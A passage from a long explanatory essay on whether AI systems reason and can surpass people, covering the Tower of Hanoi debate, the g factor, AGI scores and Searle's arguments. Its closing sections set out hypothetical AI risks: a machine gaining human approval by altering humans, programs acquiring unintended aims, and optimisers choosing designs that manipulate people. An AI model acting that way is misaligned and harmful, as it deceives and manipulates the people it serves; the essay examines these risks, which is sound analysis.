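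Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiments were at fault. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that large towers require very long answers, and a model had been seen to stop early with the explanation "to avoid making this too long".

Running out of room doesn't explain the failures with eight disks. That puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at ten tokens a move, and Claude could write 64,000. Lawsen accepts that models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop. But Shojaee and colleagues reply in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, and making an illegal move doesn't save any space.

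Later experiments also count against this explanation. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues let a model see the new position after each move before choosing the next. This didn't delay the failure either.

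Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple's researchers included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

The researchers removed these cases and pointed out that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with a two-person boat, the size Apple had used for three pairs. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. So a solution's length is a poor guide to how hard the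 problem is for a model.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs were probably in the training data, and cite the Chinese room as a reminder that someone can use a tool without understanding the problem. This is a fair objection, since the program appears in many textbooks. But listing all 32,767 moves by hand would mostly test a person's patience, and someone who understood the puzzle would probably write the program instead.

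A more promising explanation is that small errors add up. According to Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, a model working through a long, repetitive task pays slightly the wrong amount of attention to each earlier token. These errors accumulate until they are large enough to make it choose a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise level r, and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, the formula reduces to

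accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose r is 0.0001. A task of length 50 then has an accuracy of 98 per cent, but this falls to 63 per cent at length 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400. Since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, a model could go from almost always succeeding to almost always failing when someone adds three disks. This would look like a collapse in reasoning, although the noise level never changed.

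Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. It did better than the simpler assumption that every token has the same independent chance of being wrong. But it doesn't explain why models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, or why they didn't notice their mistakes. A person moving real disks would get bored and make slips too, but would usually see that a large disk was sitting on a small one.

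All these experiments used models from 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since completed nearly every game in ARC-AGI-3. Some of those games also require long sequences of correct moves, so the best current models can probably solve puzzles with more than eight disks.

### Does a language model have only language?

Another argument against machine reasoning comes from neuroscience. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review evidence that people can think without language. Brain scans show that certain areas, mostly on the left side, respond strongly when people read or listen to sentences but very little when they do sums, solve logic problems or work out what someone else is thinking.

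Some people lose nearly all their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Other people have severe intellectual disabilities but speak fluently. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language mainly helps us share our thoughts and we don't need it to have them.

Some commentators conclude that a system trained on language can't be intelligent. They argue that if language and thought are separate in the brain, a language model has at best the equivalent of our language areas, and making it larger will only make it more fluent.

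The brain evidence supports part of this. Fluent speech is weak evidence of good reasoning in people, so we shouldn't be too impressed by it in a machine.

But the rest of the inference is mistaken, because a system that learns from language can learn to do more than use language. Other parts of the brain do arithmetic, so our language areas don't have to. A language model has no other parts, and its training text contains sums, chess games, proofs and computer programs as well as conversation. From such text, Claude learned a way of adding that doesn't consist of putting words together. It also used many of the same internal patterns when Anthropic asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Reasoning models are further trained on whether their answers are right, so they learn more than what people tend to write.

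If anything, the finding that human thought doesn't depend on language makes it easier to imagine a language model whose useful calculations aren't mainly about language. Researchers have to study a particular model to learn whether it has such calculations, since they can't learn this from brain scans of people.

### Is a different way of reasoning a worse one?

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. One way to find it is to sort the links from cheapest to most expensive and accept them in that order, skipping any link between towns that are already connected. But the sorting takes more time per link as the network grows.

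Computer scientists wanted to know whether a method that makes no random choices could always finish in time proportional to the number of links. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found a method that came extremely close. Its running time has an extra factor, but that factor grows so slowly that it would hardly matter for any network anyone could build. Two years later, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran found a method that is as fast as possible, apart from a constant factor, but nobody could say exactly how fast that was.

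*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, settled the question in November 2026. As Zadeh explains in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), they proved that the number of comparisons between costs need only grow in proportion to the number of links. Pettie and Ramachandran's work implies that the same is true of the running time.

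Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes this in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the proof. Others quickly built on the proof. One researcher showed that 944 comparisons per link are always enough, and Zadeh reduced this to fewer than 5.824, partly by adapting a technique from the original proof. Zadeh also proved that some networks need more than 1.641 comparisons per link.

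Nobody knows how closely GPT-6.2 Astra's way of finding these ideas resembled a mathematician's. The clearest evidence that models use unusual methods comes from older or smaller ones doing much easier tasks, and the proof relied on earlier human work, as most proofs do. Even if the model's method was very different from ours, that would not make it worse. It led to an answer that people had sought for decades, and mathematicians can check the proof without knowing how the model found it.

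The same is true of Claude's way of adding, as long as it gives the right sums. Gemini's rule about colour codes was worse than the human one because it relied on a pattern that happened to fit the examples but didn't hold for the test grid, not because no human would have thought of it. People make this kind of mistake too, like a child who decides that every long word is a noun.

Beger and colleagues accept that non-human reasoning can be an advantage, for example in finding new patterns in protein sequences, but they think AI systems will need human abstractions to generalise and explain themselves in ways we can follow. This matters most where we can't easily check the result. A hospital that uses a model to find tumours in scans needs to know whether the model is responding to the tumour or to a label that one clinic prints in the corner, because a model that relies on the label will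 stop working on scans from elsewhere.

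## Is there one scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people?

On the yardstick reading, a machine is more intelligent than a person if it performs better, whatever method it uses. This works well for chess, because a match between them can show which is better. It is harder to say that one of them is more intelligent in general, since that seems to require a single scale that combines chess, conversation, planning a holiday and everything else we do by thinking. Several critics of AI fears deny that such a scale exists. The best reason to think one might exist comes from tests of people.

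### What the g factor measures

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that a single general factor, now known as g, explained this. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every intelligence test. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at repeating a string of digits, although the two abilities seem to have little in common.

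To extract one factor from several tests, a psychologist can find the weighted total that captures the most variation between people, which statisticians call the first principal component. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, digit memory and general knowledge, and we rescale the scores so that all three tests vary equally. Each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no tendency to rise and fall together and 1 means a perfect match. The best total then weights the tests equally and captures (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or two-thirds, of the variation. If the correlations were 0, the calculation would still produce a factor, but it would be useless because it would capture only a third of the variation, which is what each test contributes by itself.

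The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential model of human abilities, has three levels. The top level is g, and the second consists of broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory. The third consists of narrow abilities, of which there are more than 80 according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

Sarah Constantin put to the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker the idea that, if g is real, a machine might have more of it than any human. Pinker defends the use of g in studying differences between people, but he called it "completely irrelevant to AI" in his reply, which Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. He compared g to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better sound system too, but this doesn't explain how engines work, and we can't design a supercar by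 imagining a higher rating.

Pinker's comparison also helps explain why a correlation among people need not hold among machines. Good engines go with good sound systems because manufacturers put better parts into expensive cars. A tractor has a powerful engine but may have no sound system, because it isn't built to the same plan. People's brains share a plan, so anything that makes a brain work better overall could improve both vocabulary and digit memory. In the 1970s, a few lines of code could recall digits far better than any person, as Pinker points out, but the same program couldn't define a word.

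Intelligence tests are therefore much less informative about a machine than about a person. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that language models now score above the human average on such tests. They argue that the puzzles in these tests correlate with some wider ability at best "in one species", so a high score doesn't show that a model has the abilities we would expect in a person with that score.

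Machines may have a general factor of their own, though. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2024 which found that many abilities of AI systems improve together as the computing power used to train them increases. A language model that is better than its rivals at law is therefore probably better at chemistry too. But this doesn't put models and people on one scale. Speed and comfort might both rise with price among cars, and also among boats, but we couldn't use that to tell whether a particular boat is better than a particular car.

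The psychologist Howard Gardner objects to the idea of general intelligence even in people. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he thinks we are predisposed to perform a variety of specific intellectual operations, in contrast to an older picture of the mind as an all-purpose processor. They give vision as an example. Picking out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this belongs with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude a large part of what our minds do, but including it would require deciding how much it counts.

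Gardner's objection is compatible with the correlations between tests, because separate abilities can still rise and fall together, as the engine and the sound system do. But it counts against treating g as an all-purpose thinking power that someone could build into a machine. Pinker agrees with Gardner on this point, since he regards g as a statistical summary with little connection to how thinking works.

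### An AGI score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues built a 100-point scale for machines. They define AGI as an AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to divide these abilities into ten kinds, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
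| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tasks come from tests for people or resemble them. One task asks the system to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, and another asks it to draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. Retrieving memories includes not making them up, so one question asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign. (He never fought there.)

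The project's website gives scores only for these two models, which OpenAI has since replaced. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used them in November 2026. At least one gap has probably narrowed, since GPT-5 got no points for working out a hidden rule from feedback on its guesses, but GPT-6 Astra has worked out how to win nearly every game in ARC-AGI-3.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. As with Legg and Hutter's score, the weights affect the result. GPT-5 would score 79 if knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning together counted for 80 per cent of the total, but 46 if they counted for 20 per cent. We could also multiply the ten results instead of adding them, on the grounds that a mind needs all its parts. Both models would then score zero, because neither could store long-term memories.

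That last method has some justification. Reynolds (*From Checklists to Clusters*, 2025) asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions can be generally intelligent, however quickly it works. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten results as well as the total.

The choice of abilities matters as much as the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind and not the body. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor ability. A system with full marks for reasoning and language but none for sensing and movement would get 0.5 out of 1, the same as a robot that sensed and moved as well as a person but couldn't reason or use language.

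But GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the AGI score and better on seven, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead.

The AGI score can't measure how far a machine has overtaken people, because full marks mean only that it matches a well-educated adult. A model that does arithmetic a million times faster than an accountant scores no higher for its speed.

### Kelly's squirrel and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's ape

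The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He argues that nobody can rank a gorilla, a horse, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than us at most other things. He thinks people who expect AI to surpass us imagine intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius near the loud end, and room for a machine to be louder still.

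Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. Machines already exceed us in some dimensions, as calculators do in arithmetic, and will exceed us in more. He thinks we should call them different from us, not smarter, and expect a great variety of minds instead of one far superior to ours.

He is probably right about the animals, but his conclusion is too strong. We may not be able to say whether an octopus is more intelligent than a horse, but most of us would say that a gorilla is more intelligent than a cockroach. The gorilla is better at practically everything we would consider a cognitive task. So we can rank some pairs of animals even if we can't rank them all.

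Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against a scale, without claiming that comparisons are meaningless. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it works for a broader range of goals and environments. But there are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. They have three objections to using human-level intelligence as a standard.

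The standard for machine intelligence can rise once machines meet it, as it did when they mastered chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to John McCarthy, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The standard can also fall. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition or named a test. Even careful measures change over time. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into one Intelligence Index and lists 14 others as legacy tests, so a score from this year's index may not mean the same as an equal score from an earlier one.

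We can prevent this by choosing the tests in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that the AGI score has an advantage because psychologists had already worked out its structure, so nobody can quietly narrow it later to suit a particular system.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object that the standard is vague, and choosing the tests in advance doesn't make it less so. If a Model X gives a system an intelligence level of 3.56, they argue, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. For example, reasonable changes to the weights in the AGI score moved GPT-5 from 46 to 79.

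They also think the standard puts humans at the centre for no good reason. They ask why apes aren't the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. We can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we find language much easier than abstract logic, so a test built around our strengths makes us look more general than we are.

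This is a reasonable criticism of a theory of intelligence, but it matters less to someone who fears that machines will overtake people. A translator who worries about losing her job wants to know how well a machine translates, and she would still worry if she learned that dolphins would have chosen a different test. Her fear is about tasks that matter to people, so it is appropriate to compare machines and people on those tasks.

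Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", one that combines superhuman abilities with failures that hardly any human would share. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that one such blunder doesn't show that the system has very little intelligence, though it might if intelligence were a single amount. People have blind spots too. Optical illusions fool nearly all of us, and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one test doesn't show that a system is good at anything else.

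This removes some grounds for both alarm and reassurance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit the philosopher Susan Schneider with a warning that people who expect AI to become just like us before it surpasses us might be caught off guard. A strange intelligence might never pass through a stage that looked human. It could become better than every expert at something dangerous while still failing at some simple task.

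### Are people general?

If human intelligence isn't general either, AGI may be the wrong thing to look for. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in a December 2025 podcast, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that the generality of human intelligence is an illusion. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because we don't have enough memory to search through many possible continuations. In a talk described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, he said we don't notice the illusion because we can only consider problems we are able to imagine.

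Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the human brain, like the large models behind today's AI, is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. In his view, such a system could learn anything that a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

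The argument about Turing machines isn't enough to support Hassabis's conclusion. An ordinary laptop can also run any program if we give it enough time and memory, but nobody would call a laptop with no software generally intelligent. General intelligence depends on how much a system can learn with the resources it actually has. The remark about hunter-gatherers is more persuasive, because evolution can't have prepared us specifically for designing aircraft. LeCun's chess example shows only that we are much worse than machines at something we can do, and we can be able to learn a wide range of things without being the best at any of them.

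LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about the word "general" than about machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper that LeCun co-wrote, says there is no reason to expect the most capable AI systems to be good at the same things as people. It recommends measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new tasks, whether or not humans can do them. This measure is close to Chollet's definition, and someone still has to decide which tasks are important. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". So someone can reject the idea of general intelligence and still expect machines to overtake people.

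### Being better at everything

The computer scientist Ed Felten explained how this is possible in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. There may be no correct way to combine them into a single number, but Felten says that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the position than he is, because each is far better at all these skills.

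The same reasoning applies to intelligence. Suppose we give a person and two imaginary machines marks out of ten for four abilities:

| Ability | Person | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Writing software | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Negotiating | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Remembering last week's work | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Machine A beats the person in every row, so it has the higher total however we weight the abilities. We can reach this conclusion without the marks if we know who does better at each task. We can often find that out without measuring an amount of anything, as when two people play chess.

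This method fails for Machine B. With equal weights, the person and Machine B both score 26. Machine B wins by 36 to 31 if we count theorems twice, and the person wins by 34 to 27 if we count memory twice. Unless we have a reason to care more about one ability than another, neither is more intelligent overall. The two machines can't be ranked either, since Machine B is better at theorems and software and Machine A is better at the rest.

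We can compare performance on tasks such as diagnosing an illness or drafting a contract without knowing what the tasks have in common. One of Felten's readers objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder but not what intelligence consists of. That would be a problem if we had to list the hidden components of intelligence, but comparing performance doesn't require such a list.

We need to limit the list of tasks because, as Leike and Hutter proved, no agent can beat another in this way across all computable environments. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this difficulty by referring to "virtually all domains of interest". "Of interest" limits the list to what matters to us, and "virtually" allows a few exceptions. Deciding which exceptions to allow again requires a judgement about importance. If a machine surpassed us at everything except describing the smell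 of wine, most people would ignore the exception, but they might not if the exception were understanding what other people want.

Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the idea is meaningless, because the prediction makes sense only if we understand what it would be to do everything better. His argument is that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine that does everything can't match specialised machines at their own jobs. That may be true, but a machine doesn't have to beat every specialised machine to beat us. A modern phone takes worse pictures than the best modern cameras but better ones than most cameras from thirty years ago. A general AI system could also use a specialised chess program, just as a person can use a calculator.

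Pinker's objection to superintelligence was also partly a prediction. In the exchange with Aaronson, he compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. We can describe someone who flies, sees through walls and has enormous strength, and we would recognise him, but no single "superpower" produces all these abilities. Machines that fly and machines that take X-rays use quite different technologies. Pinker thought that "superintelligence" similarly lumps together many unrelated abilities, and he called the idea incoherent in this sense.

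Aaronson answered that an idea is coherent if we could recognise an example of it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent but physically impossible, whereas it isn't clear what someone asking for a square circle wants. So Pinker needed a reason to think that superintelligence couldn't exist, and Aaronson saw none. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited supply of energy all restricted the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected it for understanding advanced mathematics, so it would be surprising if the brain had come close to the physical limit.

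Aaronson also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic might reasonably have asked why one machine should be able to do such different things. It turned out that a computer can do them all by running different programs.

Pinker answered this kind of example well by pointing out that people in the 1960s also predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which we still don't have because they would be very hard to build and of doubtful benefit. He also said that AI's successes had come from engineering aimed at particular problems, and that even driving had proved much harder than he expected.

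That description was fair when GPT-3 was new, but it is much less accurate now. One family of general-purpose models has since supplied the main ideas for a proof about spanning trees and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Such different abilities coming from the same technology weakens the comparison with Superman, though it doesn't show that any machine will surpass us at everything.

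Today's systems still resemble Machine B more than Machine A. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematical problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which Artificial Analysis classes as a test of knowledge work. The tests aren't equally difficult, so these scores alone don't show that the model is better than people on one test and worse on the other. We would also need to know how people score on both.

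Felten expected this mixed state to last for quite a while, with machines passing us in one ability after another rather than all at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably always keep some advantages, as long as machines are built so differently from us.

Even if they are right, this is limited comfort. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one able to engineer and produce a pandemic virus and another able to carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or banks. Either could be worse than a ten-year-old at remembering last week's events. To worry about such a system, we need to know how good it is at a particular dangerous task, but we don't need to rank it above or below ourselves on any scale.

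### A history of ranking people

Some critics focus on why people want a scale of intelligence more than on whether one exists. Cave (2020) argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that people have long used the concept to justify power. Aristotle held that people with more reason should rule, and that those who lacked it were slaves by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, European rulers relied more on divine or inherited right. Aristotle's argument became popular again from the seventeenth century, when European states wanted to justify conquering and enslaving other peoples.

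This required a change in how people thought about the mind. Cave describes a shift from seeing it as a faculty that everyone has completely, at least at birth, to one that some people have more of than others. If intelligence is the ability to think, it can be used to rank people only if that ability comes in degrees.

Nineteenth-century scientists tried and failed to find these degrees of intelligence by measuring skulls. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first test resembling a modern IQ test, to identify children who needed special education. American psychologists who supported eugenics, the movement to control who had children, then adapted it to rank people. The US Army tested 1.75 million recruits during the First World War, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to place what he called the Nordic race above the others. He later admitted that his analysis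 of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about much stricter immigration laws.

Cave suggests that this history also contributes to the fear of superintelligence. People who grew up with the idea that the more intelligent are natural masters will easily imagine that intelligent machines will enslave them. This might also explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford observed, affluent white men warned most loudly about superintelligence. They had justified their position by their supposed intelligence, so they had the most to lose to something more intelligent.

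Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in 2023 how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she argues that calling such a system superhuman implies that being human amounts to solving problems, and makes us lose sight of what we care about most.

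"Superhuman AI" sometimes suggests a being that surpasses us in every way that matters, which is a good reason to be careful with the word "superhuman". A crane has superhuman strength, but nobody thinks it is more than human. Cave quotes a similar caution from the psychologist Ian Deary, who writes that intelligence tests don't measure wisdom, altruism or many other things we value.

However, Vallor objects only to how we describe the danger. She agrees with Bengio that putting powerful and unpredictable AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure or weapons is dangerous, and that we urgently need to govern these systems better. She says we can make this case without calling the systems superhuman.

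Cave's explanation of the fear doesn't show that the fear is mistaken either. Suppose a woman is afraid of her neighbour's dog because of a story about wolves that she heard as a child. Once we know this, we should stop treating her fear as evidence about the dog, but the dog may still bite. To find out, we would have to watch how it behaves or ask people who have met it.

In the same way, if stories about masters and slaves have made people expect machines to rebel, we can learn little about machines from how common that expectation is. This is a reason to discount films, and perhaps opinion polls, but not arguments that don't rely on the stories. Cave similarly says that some people's misuse of the science of general intelligence does not discredit the whole field, though he takes no position on the science itself.

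His explanation is also uncertain. He notes that the dominant voices in debates about AI's benefits, as well as its risks, have largely come from the same privileged group. If affluent white men are also the most prominent optimists, their prominence among the worried may show only that they dominate debates about AI in general.

The modern fear also differs from Aristotle's claim that people with more reason were entitled to rule. People who fear superintelligence think a machine might be able to rule us, not that it would have any right to. We can reject the entitlement completely and still ask whether a machine could rule us. Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines would soon surpass us depends on a claim about engineering, and what Aristotle wrote about slavery doesn't make that claim any more or less plausible.

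## Do the arguments for AI risk need machines that think like people?

A machine might be able to rule us without ranking above us on any scale of intelligence. Some critics reply that it would at least have to think, which they believe no machine can do. Their argument goes like this:

1. The fear of AI assumes that machines will become more intelligent than people.
2. Intelligence is the human ability to think.
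3. Machines don't have this ability, and faster computers won't give it to them.
4. Machines therefore won't become more intelligent than people, and the fear is unfounded.

*Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2024 Oxford University Press blog post, defends steps 2 and 3 in almost this form. It argues that human understanding depends on having a body, a language and a world to live in. An algorithm has none of these, so the post calls it "simply a category mistake" to credit one with understanding, however fast it runs. But the post does not defend step 4. It accepts that the growing speed and complexity of computation "certainly harbors potential dangers", and denies only that these dangers come from intelligence.

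The first half of step 4 follows from the earlier steps, but the second half follows only if people who fear AI use "intelligence" to mean human thinking. If they mean something else, the critics have objected to their choice of word without answering their fear.

### Searle on real motives

Searle defended all four steps in his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books. He had earlier used the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. In the review, he wrote that superintelligent computers would have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency".

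Searle argues that a person adding 2 and 2 is adding whether or not anyone else thinks so, while a pocket calculator goes through electrical states that count as addition only because we interpret them that way. He takes the same view of everything computers do, and concludes that a computer has no beliefs or desires of its own and can't decide to destroy us. If we are worried about a malicious superintelligence, he wrote, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real", and he thinks it can't be real without consciousness.

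Searle thought computers could be dangerous. He found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. He also accepted that a computer needn't be conscious to fly a plane, drive a car or win at chess.

Bill Hibbard, in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), thinks Searle is wrong because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe without first having to settle whether they were conscious. Hibbard adds that many dangers from much more capable machines don't involve malice. For example, a machine that acts to win human approval might get it by altering the humans.

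A defender of Searle could answer that people fear a superintelligence that works against them, and that perhaps only something with real desires would resist us. A landslide can kill people, but it doesn't work against them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a similar distinction, pointing out that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent this. Faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, but it did nothing to stop anyone from switching it off.

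A chess example shows that the arguments for AI risk don't need machines that think like people. Searle held that Deep Blue didn't literally play chess against Kasparov, because it wasn't conscious of playing, or of anything else. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, describes a person trapped on a giant chess board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that could crush them. That person would care about how good Deep Blue's moves were, not whether it met a definition of "chess player". Unlike a landslide, Deep Blue would choose moves to defeat each defence the person tried.

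In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström gives a subtler chess example. A modern program plays many fast games against itself and adjusts how much weight it gives to different features of a position. It may come to give a high value to having both its rooks in the third column, and it will then tend to move them there, although no programmer told it to. Häggström calls this a "z-desire" (z for zombie), a state that affects the program's moves as a desire would, whether or not anything is felt.

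This shows that a machine that isn't conscious can acquire aims its programmers never gave it, which Searle thought impossible. It doesn't show that any machine will form a z-desire to harm people. Searle also accepted that nothing in the Chinese room argument prevents a computer program from duplicating all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A program that duplicated a murderer's behaviour would be as dangerous as the murderer.

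Searle also compared the brain with the heart. An artificial heart has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. He argued that an artificial brain would likewise have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not just simulate them. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) calls this the important part of the review, because it raises the question of how much of our biochemistry those powers need. The answer may matter a great deal for consciousness, but whatever it is, people can carry out a simulated strategist's plan, just as they can use a computer's sums.

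Searle could still be right to reassure us if machines need consciousness to plan as well as we do. MIRI accepts that we can't rule this out, since nobody knows what consciousness does for us. But we would have to discover that unconscious machines plan worse than we do, and we can't do that by deciding what "intelligence" means.

### Rao's bus timetable and Pinker's alpha males

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao objects to the word "intelligence" itself. He groups "general intelligence" with "sentience", "consciousness", "intentionality" and "self-awareness" as "pseudo-traits". He thinks these words point to something real in us, but so vaguely that we can't reason with them. In his view, people who fear AI make matters worse by adding "super". They see that a program looks 30 moves ahead where a person looks two, and conclude that it is more intelligent.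 Rao replies that a printed bus timetable arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead. They also assume that the program's other mental traits have grown, and end up imagining a godlike being with plans of its own.

Rao thinks we can sensibly talk about a super-mind only if there is "something it is like" to be it, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for having experiences, as a bat presumably does. For the sake of argument, Rao allows that a computer with a salamander's abilities might have experiences. He denies that language models such as GPT-3 do, because he thinks internet text isn't about a world in the way a baby's visual input is. He considers a robot with a body a better candidate, but thinks a robot super-mind is about as likely as ghosts.

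The timetable is a good answer to anyone who measures intelligence by counting moves. But unlike a timetable, which stays the same when the road closes, a chess program chooses its next move based on its opponent's last one. Rao is also right that nobody should infer grand intentions from a program's skill at Go.

It is much less clear why experience should matter. In a LessWrong discussion of Rao's essay, one reader complained that it "has very little to do with AI fears". Evolution, for example, can do harm without experiencing anything. It has no mind or plan, but it keeps producing viruses that spread among us, including variants that evade our acquired immunity. If it worked a thousand times faster and viruses didn't depend on living hosts, it might kill us all.

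Blind search by a computer could be dangerous in a similar way. Suppose a computer generates vast numbers of designs for an industrial robot, simulates what each would do to the world, and keeps the one whose effects come closest to some target. A design has no effects unless someone builds it, so the chosen design will probably be one that people find very attractive, whether or not it is good for them. The computer doesn't need to experience anything to do this. Nobody has enough computing power to search blindly, so a practical system would have to get close to the target in far fewer attempts. We could call that ability intelligence, but it isn't one of Rao's pseudo-traits, because we can measure it by counting the attempts.

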